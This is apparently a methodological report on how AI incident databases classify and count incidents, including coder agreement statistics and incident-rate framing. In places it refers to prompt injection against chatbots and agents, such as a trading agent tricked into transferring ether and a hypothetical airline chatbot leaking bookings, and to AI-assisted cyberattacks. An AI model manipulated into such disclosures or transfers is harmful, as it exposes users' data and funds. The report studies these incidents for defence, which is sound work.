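Entries vary widely in how much activity they cover. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) is about one attacker. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over a year. OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026) covers an annual report by the security company CrowdStrike, including its claim that AI-enabled attacks rose by 89%. The AI Incident Database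 would normally treat studies of many attacks, like the last two, as issues unless they described particular events.

The DeepSeek entry also shows how easy it is to overstate AI's part in an attack. According to the explanation, the autonomous attacks failed because they couldn't get past authentication, while the same person's manual attacks stole data. Yet the explanation also describes the autonomous attacks as having "directly contributed to offensive cyber operations". A user who saw only the title could easily conclude that the AI had stolen the data.

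The monitor has no category for attacks on AI systems, so an October 2026 article on @IT, a Japanese technology news site, used its writer's own classification of the entries. Of about 9,900 entries from August 2024 to August 2026, about 240, or roughly 2%, described attacks on AI. Only some of those involved confirmed exploitation and damage, and most of the confirmed cases were in the second year.

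The 2% figure depends on one person's judgement, as the article makes clear, and on what the press chose to report. The author also concluded from the cases that attackers targeted what the system accepted as input and what it could do, rather than the inside of the model. The author therefore advises companies introducing AI agents to start by checking what each agent connects to and what it has permission to do. This is good evidence that the connection facet is useful to defenders, but anyone checking the finding would first have to find the same 240 entries.

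MIT's labels can help find some of the security incidents in the AI Incident Database. Of the 988 labelled incidents, 76 (8%) are under "privacy and security". But that domain includes leaks without an attacker and excludes any attack that the automated process labelled as misuse.

### How the collections compare

The collections differ in what they count as one record and in which facts they attach to it.

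| Collection | Where its records come from | What one record covers | Fields useful for classification | Attacks on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submitted reports, mostly from public media, that editors review | An event with harm or near harm | Date, developer, deployer, party harmed, systems | Included if they cause harm or nearly do, but without a field of their own |
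| OECD monitor | Mostly news stories, processed partly by software | An event, or sometimes a study of many events | Harm type, incident or hazard, the system's task | Included, but without a category |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database's reports | An incident in that database | Risk domain, cause, severity, confidence in the classification | One of MIT's subdomains |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Research papers and media | Mainly a weakness | Links to public vulnerability records | Included, often without a victim |
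| Agent Incident Registry (AIR) | 17 kinds of public source | An event, a disclosure or a demonstration | Autonomy, attack surface, disclosure class, realised harm | Separate from accidents and demonstrations |
| AI Hacking Incidents | Publications by AI companies, security firms, governments and the press | An operation in which attackers reportedly used AI | Evidence grade, AI's share of the attack, model | Not its main subject |

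AIAAIC is most similar to the first two collections. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* groups all three as collections of public information about AI harms, and contrasts them with AVID, which emphasises vulnerabilities. AIAAIC covers controversies as well as incidents, so a record there does not have to describe an attack or even a single event.

Bieringer and colleagues describe MITRE's initiative for sharing AI incidents as similar to their taxonomy but less detailed about a system's intended purpose, suppliers and existing safeguards. Those are some of the deployment and connection facts that are hardest to find in the news, so a scheme that people inside companies can report to would waste an opportunity by leaving them out.

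The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies reports from the AI Incident Database rather than collecting its own. A language model assigns the labels, using a system that the company Arcola AI built and runs, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. The tracker rates severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) across ten types of harm, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. These ratings let users rank incidents in a way the database's own fields don't allow. But the tracker can't recover facts missing from the reports, and it has the same gaps in coverage as the database.

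The tracker also assigns each incident a risk level under the EU's AI Act. It classes 5% of incidents as "unacceptable", meaning the Act would prohibit the system, and 26% as "high risk". These figures are rough at best, because the Act's categories depend heavily on what a system is for, and news reports may describe only what the system did.

Connecting incidents to vulnerabilities is also difficult. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections and found that only four link to CVE, the standard public list of software vulnerabilities. Neither the AI Incident Database nor the OECD monitor does. If the airline learned of a flaw in its chatbot, it could not use the flaw's CVE number to look up thefts in either collection. The comparison may be slightly out of date in places. It lists 31 case studies for MITRE in July 2026, but MITRE's September 2025 release already had 33.

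*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) argues that existing databases lack both detail and a common structure, and proposes new fields such as severity. Such fields would help people search for serious incidents, but they will stay empty if the sources don't contain the information, as AIR's tool-access field has.

### How AI Hacking Incidents grades evidence

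*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a website that tracks cyberattacks in which attackers reportedly used AI. On 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks since January 2023, each with one of three grades.

| Grade | Evidence that attackers used AI | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states it and has evidence, such as logs or recovered prompts | 146 |
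| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers it from traces such as code that a language model seems to have written | 110 |
| Suspected | It is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or an attacker's own claim | 33 |

The grade lets the site include doubtful cases without presenting them as certain. A company looking for early warnings can read all 289, while a researcher who needs direct evidence can use just the 146. Without the grade, the people running the site would have to either leave out useful warnings or mix them with well-documented attacks.

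The AI Incident Database handles doubt mainly through wording. Its editors put "allegedly" or "reportedly" in a title when a claim is unproven, and state a fact directly if a company has admitted it or a court has found it. This is careful, but users can't easily sort incidents by the strength of the evidence. The MIT tracker's confidence field applies to the classification, so it can't be used for this either. A language model could assign high confidence to classifying a story as fraud even if the story is wrong.

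The evidence grade should also be separate from the outcome. One of the site's "confirmed" cases is an attempt to deceive the password company LastPass by faking its chief executive's voice. The grade means there is good evidence of AI use, so it would be a mistake to read it as "confirmed harm".

"Confirmed" also does not mean that several independent sources agree. The site records the number of independent publishers separately. It lists 57 attacks with two or more, 201 with one, and 31 known only through an incident database. Even if all 57 were confirmed, 89 of the 146 confirmed attacks would lack a second independent publisher. An AI company's logs may be excellent evidence of what its model did, but often nobody else can check them.

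Another field records how much of the attack the AI carried out. The AI assisted a person in 197 cases, was semi-autonomous in 67 and acted on its own in 25. The site's fields don't clearly separate AI as a tool from AI as a target. For example, the site lists fraudulent prompts to an AI agent in March 2025, apparently the case in which a trading agent transferred 55.5 ether. It labels the case "assisted a human", although the agent was the target. A field for the AI's causal role would make such cases easy to find.

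### Comparing incidents with vendors' policies

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, the study of 264 AI vendors, examined whether companies ask for reports about the problems that actually occur. The researchers extracted 1,130 entries from the AI Incident Database, covering the period up to December 2024. They removed duplicates, applied MIT's categories and kept the incidents involving vendors in their sample. This left 320 incidents (319 in the results), linked to 47 vendors.

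The comparison with vendors' policies therefore rests on about 320 incidents. The figure of 1,130 is probably not a count of distinct incidents, because Paeth and colleagues counted only a little over 750 a few months earlier.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. Vendors were more interested in attacks such as copying a model or accessing another customer's data. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, for example, emphasized model theft and specially altered inputs, although the related categories accounted for less than 10% of incidents.

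Part of this mismatch probably comes from the sources. As the researchers acknowledge, misinformation attracts news coverage, whereas a company may fix a security flaw quietly or never notice the attack. Vulnerability reporting policies also exist mainly to find fixable flaws, and a company can't patch a model's tendency to make things up the way it patches a faulty login. The researchers recommend that vendors at least monitor these problems and give people a separate way to report them, even if vendors don't accept them as vulnerabilities.

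MIT's categories also match the vendors' policies only loosely. The study matches technical vulnerabilities to two subdomains, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" and "lack of capability or robustness", which together account for 29% of incidents. The second includes ordinary failures, such as a car not recognising a stop sign. Its parent domain makes up 25% of incidents, so the share that are actual attacks and vulnerabilities could be as little as 4%. A field recording whether there was an attacker would have allowed a much better comparison.

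The paper also gives 47% as the combined share of toxic content and false information, which can't be right if the broader domains containing them add up to 41%. The 41% figure fits the rest of the results better.

### Collections with a commercial interest

At least three collections have ties to companies. AIR's creators work for a seller of agent security products, and Bieringer and colleagues list two others, Huntr and AIRD, as run by industry. Huntr, a platform that rewards people for finding flaws, has more than 2,300 entries, and AIRD, a collection of AI security problems, has more than 2,000. Both contain reproducible cases, which makes individual entries easier to check.

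Security companies benefit if attacks seem common, although their staff and data may also let them find cases nobody else would. Avoiding company-run collections would not remove this influence. AI Hacking Incidents relies partly on security firms for its evidence, especially for the "strong" grade, and CrowdStrike's 89% figure appears in a monitor run by an intergovernmental organisation. It therefore helps to check who published the original claim as well as who runs the collection.

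## Testing whether coders agree and whether reports hold the facts

Coders can mislabel an incident even when its source is reliable. If two careful people read the same reports of the booking theft and one records an attack while the other records a failure, the number of attacks in a database depends on who did the coding. Anyone who plans to rely on a scheme should therefore first test it by having at least two people apply it separately to the same incidents.

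### From codebook to test

A codebook is the written set of rules that coders follow. For each field, it should give the question, the permitted answers, the evidence each answer requires and a few borderline cases. For the question "Was there an attacker?", the rules might be:

- "yes" if a source shows that someone deliberately tried to make the system do something its operator would forbid;
- "no" if a source gives another explanation for the event;
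- "unknown" if the sources do neither.

A useful borderline case is a passenger who asks a chatbot for a refund six times until it gives in. Coders will probably disagree about how to classify this unless the codebook covers it.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of failures in services that run AI models, shows the whole procedure. Two people used a draft rulebook to sort about a fifth of 156 incidents into four root causes, such as infrastructure failures and operational failures. They settled their disagreements and rewrote the rules. Five engineers then divided up the incidents and labeled them, and 31 incidents got a second, independent label. The two labels matched for about 90% of those 31 incidents.

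The way coders disagree about a field suggests how to fix it. If one coder often writes "unknown" where the other writes "yes", the rule about evidence is unclear. If one writes "yes" where the other writes "no", the definition probably needs work. If rewriting the rule or definition doesn't help, the scheme's designers can merge some of the answers or drop the field. They should test the new rules on new incidents, because the coders have already discussed the old ones and would agree about them anyway.

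The test should also include some records that arguably don't belong in the collection. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* criticises AIAAIC for listing smog from the gas turbines of an xAI data centre, since no use of AI caused the smog. Coders who disagree about whether to include such records will produce different totals even if they agree on every label.

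### The Jaccard index

The Jaccard index suits fields where coders can add as many tags as they like. It is the number of tags that both coders used, divided by the number of different tags that either of them used. Suppose two people tag the booking theft:

- Both use "prompt injection", "public chatbot", "customer data" and "data disclosed".
- Only the first coder adds "financial loss".
- Only the second adds "excessive permissions" and "reputation damage".

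The first coder used five tags and the second used six, with four in common. Together they used seven different tags (5 + 6 − 4), so the index is 4/7, or 0.57. The index ranges from 0, when the lists have no tags in common, to 1, when they are identical.

The index does not correct for agreement by chance. If nearly every incident in a collection involves a public chatbot, two coders will usually agree on that tag even if neither reads the reports.

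### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa does allow for luck, and suits fields where each coder picks one answer. It compares the coders' actual agreement with the agreement expected if each had handed out the same answers at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders decide whether each of 100 incidents was an attack, a kappa of 1 means they agreed on every incident, and a kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than expected by chance.

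| | Second coder: attack | Second coder: not an attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: attack | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| First coder: not an attack | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

1. They agree on 2 + 88 = 90 incidents, so observed agreement is 0.90.
2. Each coder marks 7% as attacks and 93% as not. By chance, they would agree on 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.87 of the incidents.
3. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23.

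Almost all of the 90% agreement comes from incidents that obviously weren't attacks. At least one coder saw an attack in 12 incidents, but both did in only two of those, so a researcher who wanted a list of attacks would get a quite different one from each coder.

If the coders had instead agreed on 45 attacks and 45 other incidents, again with five disagreements each way, raw agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. Kappa depends on how common each answer is, so comparing it across collections is risky. Attacks on AI systems are rare in general collections of AI incidents, so raw agreement about them will nearly always be misleadingly high.

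Kappa can still be high when one answer dominates. In *AiCEF* (2022), two people marked which words in reports of cyber incidents named the attacker, the attack or the victim. Most words were irrelevant, but kappa was 0.98. But spotting the victim's name in a sentence is much easier than deciding what kind of incident the sentence describes.

For ordered scales such as severity, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With the usual quadratic weights, a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one. By a common convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher values are "almost perfect". These labels don't show whether a field is coded reliably enough for a particular purpose.

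### Tests with human coders

Bieringer and colleagues tested their taxonomy of AI security incidents in two rounds. Two of them coded 16 incidents and changed several questions as a result. Three of them then tagged five incidents with the revised version, and the Jaccard index ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 across the incidents, with a mean of 0.71. Two coders who each applied 12 tags to an incident would score 0.71 if they had ten tags in common.

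This evidence is encouraging but weak. Five incidents cannot represent the variety of attacks on AI, and all three coders had helped write the taxonomy, so people who know it only from its codebook would probably agree less. The coders disagreed most about harm, where two of them had much less background than the third, and about whether an incident could affect other AI systems. Training and clearer guidance might fix the disagreement about harm. The second disagreement is harder to fix because there seems to be no standard way to judge whether an attack would work on other systems.

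Perfect agreement on a small sample is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an engineer from Meta classified 20 AI failures without seeing the author's labels and matched all 20. The author calls this "strong evidence" that the categories are unambiguous. But if the two would agree on only 86% of incidents in the long run, they would still have about a 5% chance of matching on all 20. The engineer also found four cases ambiguous. In two of them, an AI system had invented legal advice or citations, which fitted one category by mechanism and another by consequence.

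Kumar and colleagues had a second person review all 487 records in their registry, AIR. They rightly don't report an agreement figure, because the reviewer could see the existing labels and people tend to accept a plausible label. The review could still catch omissions and inconsistencies, and it covered every record, which few independent tests do.

They also flagged 113 records in which the AI's causal role was debatable, and calculated how much those records could change the results. By their labels, real harm occurred in 33% of the cases where an agent acted. Leaving out the debatable records gives 32%, and reassigning them in the most extreme ways gives 27% to 42%. Unlike a kappa, this calculation shows how far uncertainty about one label could move a result. It doesn't replace an independent test, since the flag covers only doubts that the coders noticed.

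There appears to be no published agreement figure for CSET's labels, and the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page gives none. Two people classified each incident independently, and the database lists one coder's labels separately, so an outsider could perhaps calculate their agreement if those labels date from before the peer review.

### Labels from language models

Bieringer and colleagues also tried ChatGPT on incidents from the AI Incident Database. Its agreement with the human coders was about 0.55. If ChatGPT and a person each used 12 tags, that score would mean they shared eight or nine. The researchers concluded that language models should only assist people with this work. Later models may do better.

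MIT is more optimistic about its AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to assign labels. The tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* page claims that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The page still described the supporting article as "forthcoming" in November 2026. A May 2026 copy of MIT's *How is AI harming us?* acknowledged that nobody had yet completed a systematic validation study.

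The best available support is a pilot study, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), in which two reviewers independently classified ten incidents under five taxonomies, then agreed on a final label for each rating. MIT compared eight models' labels with these. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did at least as well as the human benchmark on three taxonomies. On the EU AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight models scored below zero, which is worse than chance.

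MIT then used Opus 4.6 to examine the models' mistakes on the risk levels and suggest clearer instructions. With these instructions, Opus 4.6 reached the human benchmark on all five taxonomies. But MIT retested it on the same ten incidents that had shaped the instructions. MIT recognises this problem and plans a larger study with some incidents held back.

The benchmark is also low. The two reviewers' weighted kappa for severity of harm was only 0.31, so a model can match that level of agreement without being reliable. For the taxonomies with one rating per incident, a single changed label moves raw agreement by ten percentage points. The pilot covered ten types of harm, but the tracker now has 13.

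A model also has an advantage when its agreement with two experts' consensus is compared with the experts' agreement with each other. Suppose each expert answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If their discussion always produces the right answer, a model that is right only 68% of the time will agree with the consensus as often as the experts agree with each other, although it is less accurate than either of them. It would be fairer to have a third expert classify the incidents and to compare that person's answers with the consensus too.

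Mengesha and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the model as one more coder and comparing it with each person separately. They asked whether incidents matched a narrow description, such as an injury involving a self-driving vehicle. For vehicles, average kappa was 0.69 between the model and a person and 0.56 between two people. For chatbots, it was 0.81 and 0.68. However, they call the exercise a sanity check, and they had only three or four human coders per topic, ran one model once, and suspect one person may have seen the model's labels.

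In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), by contrast, two researchers agreed more with each other than with a language model. The model identified which work tasks were involved in 286 incidents, and the researchers then recorded whether they agreed with its answers. Kappa was 0.89 between the researchers and 0.76 between the model and their consensus. Both figures may be too high because the researchers were reacting to the model's answers.

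Labels from several models still need human checks, because the models may share the same mistakes. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, three models classified each record, but the researchers could check the labels' accuracy by hand only for the security records, not for the 342 drawn from news coverage. Checking the news records would have been most useful, because most AI incident databases consist largely of news coverage.

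Language models are still useful for a first pass through thousands of reports. A cautious approach would be to have people check a random sample of each category, plus every record where the models' labels differ. They should code the sample before they see those labels.

### Are outcomes easier to code than causes?

No published test appears to show directly that coders of AI security incidents agree more about what happened than about why, though it seems natural that they would. Several studies have tested one kind of field or the other.

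| Test | What people had to decide | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues, self-driving vehicles | Whether the specified harm occurred | Kappa 0.80 |
| Mengesha and colleagues, self-driving vehicles | Whether the party at risk fitted the description | Kappa 0.67 |
| Mengesha and colleagues, chatbots | Whether the specified harm occurred | Kappa 0.87 |
| Mengesha and colleagues, chatbots | Whether the party at risk fitted the description | Kappa 0.51 |
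| MIT's pilot | How severe the harm was | Weighted kappa 0.31 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | The root cause | Kappa 0.89 |

People agreed well on whether a specific harm had occurred, but poorly on how serious harm was. They also agreed very well on causes in the study of AI services, where the coders were engineers who probably had better technical information than a newspaper reader would. These results come from different incidents and coders, so they can't show whether people agree more on outcomes than on causes. MIT's pilot comes closest to a direct comparison because the same reviewers rated both harm and causes. But it combines intent, timing and the responsible party into one measure, and tests the severity of harm instead of whether a particular outcome occurred.

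Judging by the figures, the wording of a question seems to matter at least as much as its subject. Coders should agree more often on "Did anyone outside the airline receive passengers' data?" than on "How serious was the breach?", though both are about outcomes. To test this directly, researchers could have the same people code outcome, intent and cause for the same hundred or so security incidents, then report kappa for each field.

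### Facts that the sources lack

Coders can also agree perfectly on a field that contains no information. AIR's field for an agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487 records. Two coders who wrote "unknown" every time would have 100% raw agreement, but kappa would be undefined because chance agreement would also be 100%.

Shared "unknown" answers can inflate raw agreement, and this is harder to notice when coders find answers for some incidents. If both coders write "unknown" for 80 of 100 incidents and agree on ten of the other 20, raw agreement is 90%, but it is only 50% for the 20 incidents where at least one coder found an answer. Anyone who publishes an agreement figure should therefore also publish the share of unknowns.

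The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, an earlier version of CSET's taxonomy, shows how often coders got stuck. It covers about 100 incidents.

| Question | Incidents marked unclear or unknown |
|---|---|
| Did harm occur, or was it a near miss? | 44 |
| Did the system act as the people responsible for it expected? | 24 |
| What kind of failure in the AI system was involved? | 22 |
| How severe was the harm? | 16 |

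The question about outcome was the hardest to answer, which is more evidence that outcomes can be hard to code. Severity has fewer unknowns partly because its definition includes harm that nearly occurred, so a coder could rate it without deciding whether harm had occurred.

Coders using the same version of CSET's taxonomy can record "unknown" as "none". They mark the field for deaths "false" if there is no evidence that anyone died, and all 92 incidents without a recorded death are marked "false" rather than "unclear". This is reasonable when a robot falls into a fountain, but less so when a report about faulty medical software doesn't mention what happened to the patients. MIT's severity scale has a similar flaw, since "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. CSET's later version is better on one such question. According to the AI Incident Database,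 coders answer "no" if the technology's behaviour cannot be linked to the harm, and "maybe" if the link is unclear.

 

A field that is mostly unknown should not be analysed, because the missing answers could reverse the result. The sources for 390 of AIR's 487 records don't establish how the safeguards performed. If the safeguards had failed in 60 of the other 97 cases (62%), the true share of failures across all records could be anywhere from 12%, if they held in every unknown case, to 92%, if they failed in every one. That range spans 80 percentage points, the same as the share of unknowns. The known cases are also a poor guide to the rest because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, people seldom report safeguards that worked. They leave the field out of their quantitative analysis for this reason.

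There is no agreed limit on how many unknowns a field can have. Half seems a sensible maximum for publishing totals, because beyond that the possible range is wider than 50 percentage points. A field with more unknowns can still help an engineer find individual examples of failed safeguards, though nobody should calculate a failure rate from them.

Fields differ greatly in how much information is missing, even among those that describe the system. In CSET's later data, coders marked the sector of deployment "unclear" only once in about 270 labels, because a news story nearly always mentions whether an incident happened in a hospital or a shop. Details such as the version of the AI system are much harder to find, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*. More training for coders won't fill those gaps, so the field has to stay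 "unknown" unless someone asks the operator.

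## What counts of classified incidents can and cannot show

A count of incidents could mislead even if coders agreed on every label and filled in every field, because the count also depends on what the collection treats as one incident, where the collectors looked, and how much people were using the systems involved.

### What one record stands for

Kumar and colleagues reduced AIR's 602 candidates to 487 records by merging 115 duplicates. They looked for candidates that shared an identifier, a source, a quotation, a vendor and date, or a similar title, and a person checked every proposed match. Without this step, the total would have been 24% higher for the same events.

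AIR records a campaign once, however many victims it has, and a coordinated announcement once, even if it covers several products. Its percentages therefore describe records, not victims.

The AI Incident Database's editors may also treat a coordinated operation as one incident, but they usually prefer separate incidents if sources independently document different victims, dates or countries. They can also record both the whole operation and individual events within it. Suppose a gang steals bookings from 30 airlines, and one theft leads to a well-documented court case. Atherton and McGregor's rules would allow one incident for the campaign and another for that theft, and the same newspaper report could support both. Anyone adding up incidents would then count the theft twice.

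The OECD's monitor leaves most of these decisions to software. It adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says later ones will probably become a separate event. If newspapers reported the booking theft on Monday, the airline confirmed it a week later and a passenger sued in the spring, the monitor could list three events. The software catches some of these duplicates by finding the ten existing entries most similar to the new one and using a language model to decide whether any of them belong together. This step could still miss the lawsuit if its summary doesn't closely resemble the summary of the theft.

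Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. They found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Entries had risen almost tenfold and cases threefold, but four cases are too few to establish a trend.

Counting harmful conversations instead of incidents also changes the result. In the AI Incident Database, the same search found two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two of the 12 records described problems across many users or chatbots.

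### How the mix of sources changes the result

Of AIR's 487 records, 184 involve realised harm. That share changes a great deal if a researcher excludes events that became public in certain ways.

| Records included | Total | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 487 | 184 | 38% |
| All except responsible disclosures | 288 | 182 | 63% |
| Only attacks in the wild and safety failures | 202 | 179 | 89% |

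None of these figures is the probability that an AI agent will harm someone. The 38% depends largely on how many flaws researchers chose to publish. If they published another 200 next year, none with a victim, the share would fall to 27% even if agents were causing as much harm as before. The 89% isn't a failure rate either, because attacks and failures tend to become public when somebody gets hurt, while cases where an agent ignores a malicious email are rarely reported.

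A single publisher can also change the figures. Kumar and colleagues concentrate on 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involve realised harm. One independent research site was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40% but also removes more than half of the records.

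The usual 95% interval for the 24% figure runs from 20% to 29%. It treats each record as independent, which is unrealistic when one site supplied 75 of them. Kumar and colleagues therefore also resampled whole sources, keeping each site's records together, and the interval widened to run from 15% to 38%. This wider interval still covers only the uncertainty within the collection, because resampling cannot account for incidents that nobody published.

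Comparisons by the AI's causal role have the same problem. Of the 36 records in which a person acted on an AI system's output, 31 (86%) involve realised harm, compared with 33% of those in which an agent acted. Researchers can demonstrate an attack on an agent without hurting anyone, whereas bad advice usually attracts attention only after someone has followed it, so the difference doesn't show that bad advice is more dangerous than a badly behaved agent.

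### Does more autonomy mean more harm?

Among the same 336 records, 54% of those for fully autonomous systems involve realised harm, compared with 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 8% each for assistants and approval-gated copilots. Splitting the records by how they became public changes this pattern, so these shares alone do not show that autonomy causes harm.

| Level of autonomy | All records: realised harm | Attacks in the wild and safety failures: realised harm | Disclosures and demonstrations: realised harm |
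|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval-gated copilot | 2 of 25 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, attacks in the wild and safety failures nearly always involve realised harm, while disclosures and demonstrations hardly ever do. The levels differ mainly in how common each type of record is. Attacks in the wild and safety failures make up 8% of the records for assistants and 56% of those for fully autonomous systems, which is close to the difference in the share of records with realised harm.

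Kumar and colleagues also calculated what the shares would be across the full registry if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure classes. The adjusted shares are 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, in the order of the table's rows, so most of the pattern disappears. The figure for copilots is especially fragile because it relies on one attack in the wild and two safety failures, or on two attacks and one failure.

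This doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. Systems that act without approval may fail more often, which would partly explain why so many of their records are failures rather than demonstrations. In that case, giving every level the same mix of failures and demonstrations would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many tasks each kind of system performs, including those without incidents, and compare systems that do similar work.

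### Incidents that never reach a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident has to pass before it appears in a public database:

1. Someone can detect the harm.
2. Someone recognises that AI was involved.
3. Someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's definition.

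The losses at each stage multiply. If 70% of booking thefts passed each of the six stages, only about 12% would reach the database (0.7⁶). If 80% passed each stage, about 26% would reach it, and the number of recorded thefts would more than double even if the number of actual thefts stayed the same.

An attack that leaves no trace goes uncounted because of the first stage. If an airline finds its bookings for sale but never learns that the thief got them through the chatbot, the incident is lost at the second. If a company discovers both the theft and its route but tells nobody, the incident is lost at the fourth. These losses probably differ by type of attack, so even the proportions in a database may be wrong. For example, a prompt that makes a chatbot say something outrageous is easier to screenshot than an attempt to copy a model through repeated questions.

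The fifth stage depends on few people. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read. A few active contributors joining or leaving could noticeably change the number of incidents recorded.

Collections also change their methods. The OECD's monitor switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models in November 2024, and the OECD began relabelling earlier entries. A graph that crosses that date mixes two methods unless the relabelling is complete. In the AI Incident Database, merging two entries for the same company can suddenly raise that company's count. Atherton and McGregor therefore advise researchers to give the date of the database copy they used. They also warn that a product may have changed substantially between 2022 and 2026 while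 keeping its name, which makes a rising count for a chatbot hard to interpret.

Using each category's share of the total avoids some of these problems, but a share can fall while the count rises. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. If reports about privacy rose from 20 out of 100 to 30 out of 300, their share would halve even though their number grew by 50%. The themes the paper calls "declining" therefore make up a smaller share of the coverage, but the number of incidents of that kind may have increased.

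### Separating harm from use

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of those events recorded

A rising count could come from any of them. Mengesha and colleagues propose a framework for telling them apart, which starts with a precise question. They call its four parts SORT: subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. For the airlines, a question might be:

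- Subject: among customers' conversations with airline chatbots
- Opportunity: in which the chatbot can read bookings and text from outsiders
- Risk event: how many disclose another passenger's booking
- Timeframe: per calendar year?

The analyst then estimates harm (the number of risk events) and exposure (the number of opportunities) separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources, and if those are inadequate, asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains.

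The two trends together give one of four trajectories.

| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| Use rising | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Escalating: act urgently |
| Use falling | Receding: continue as before | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |

If the evidence can't establish the direction of either trend, or if one of them is nearly flat, the verdict is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues treat this as a finding because it shows what data someone would need to collect.

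### When incidents double and use triples

Suppose airline chatbots disclosed 10 bookings in one million conversations last year, and 20 in three million this year. The rate has fallen by a third, from 10 to 6.7 per million conversations, so the trajectory is "mitigating". That label does not reflect that twice as many passengers had their data exposed this year.

The verdict also depends on how accurate the four numbers are. The framework gives each an uncertainty factor. A factor of 1.5 means there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between the estimate divided by 1.5 and the estimate multiplied by 1.5. If all four numbers have that factor, this year's rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.5 times last year's, so it might have risen by half. The framework's formula then gives about 57% for "mitigating", 10% for "escalating" and 33% for "unclassifiable". With a factor of 1.1, the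 range narrows to 0.55 to 0.81 times last year's rate, and the fall is fairly clear.

This assumes that the same share of disclosures became public in both years. If journalists found every disclosure last year but only half of them this year, the true number rose from 10 to 40 and the rate went up by a third. If they found half last year and all of them this year, the true number stayed at 20 and the rate fell by two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a stable bias cancels out in a comparison of two periods, which is an advantage of looking at trends. But stability is often the most doubtful assumption, and coverage of AI has been changing quickly.

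### What the denominator has to include

The three million conversations may be the wrong ones to count. Perhaps most of the growth came from simple chatbots that answer questions about luggage and can't open a booking. If conversations with chatbots that can read bookings rose only from 400,000 to 600,000, then the increase from 10 to 20 disclosures would be a rise from 25 to 33 per million, which would count as "escalating".

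The systems in the denominator therefore have to be classified by deployment and connection as well as counted. For the airlines, the denominator should include only live systems that customers can use and that can read both bookings and text from outsiders. Comparing autonomous and supervised chatbots would require a separate total for each level of autonomy. The outcome facet defines which events go in the numerator, and the numerator and denominator have to cover the same systems and dates.

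Incident databases can't supply the denominator for an incident rate, because they record facets only for systems that were involved in an incident. An airline whose chatbot was involved in one knows how many uneventful conversations the chatbot had and what it could read at the time, but public data of this kind doesn't exist for most AI harms. The incidents to count in the numerator can be just as hard to identify. Since AIR's tool-access field is unknown in every record, nobody could use it to find the incidents that involved a particular tool.

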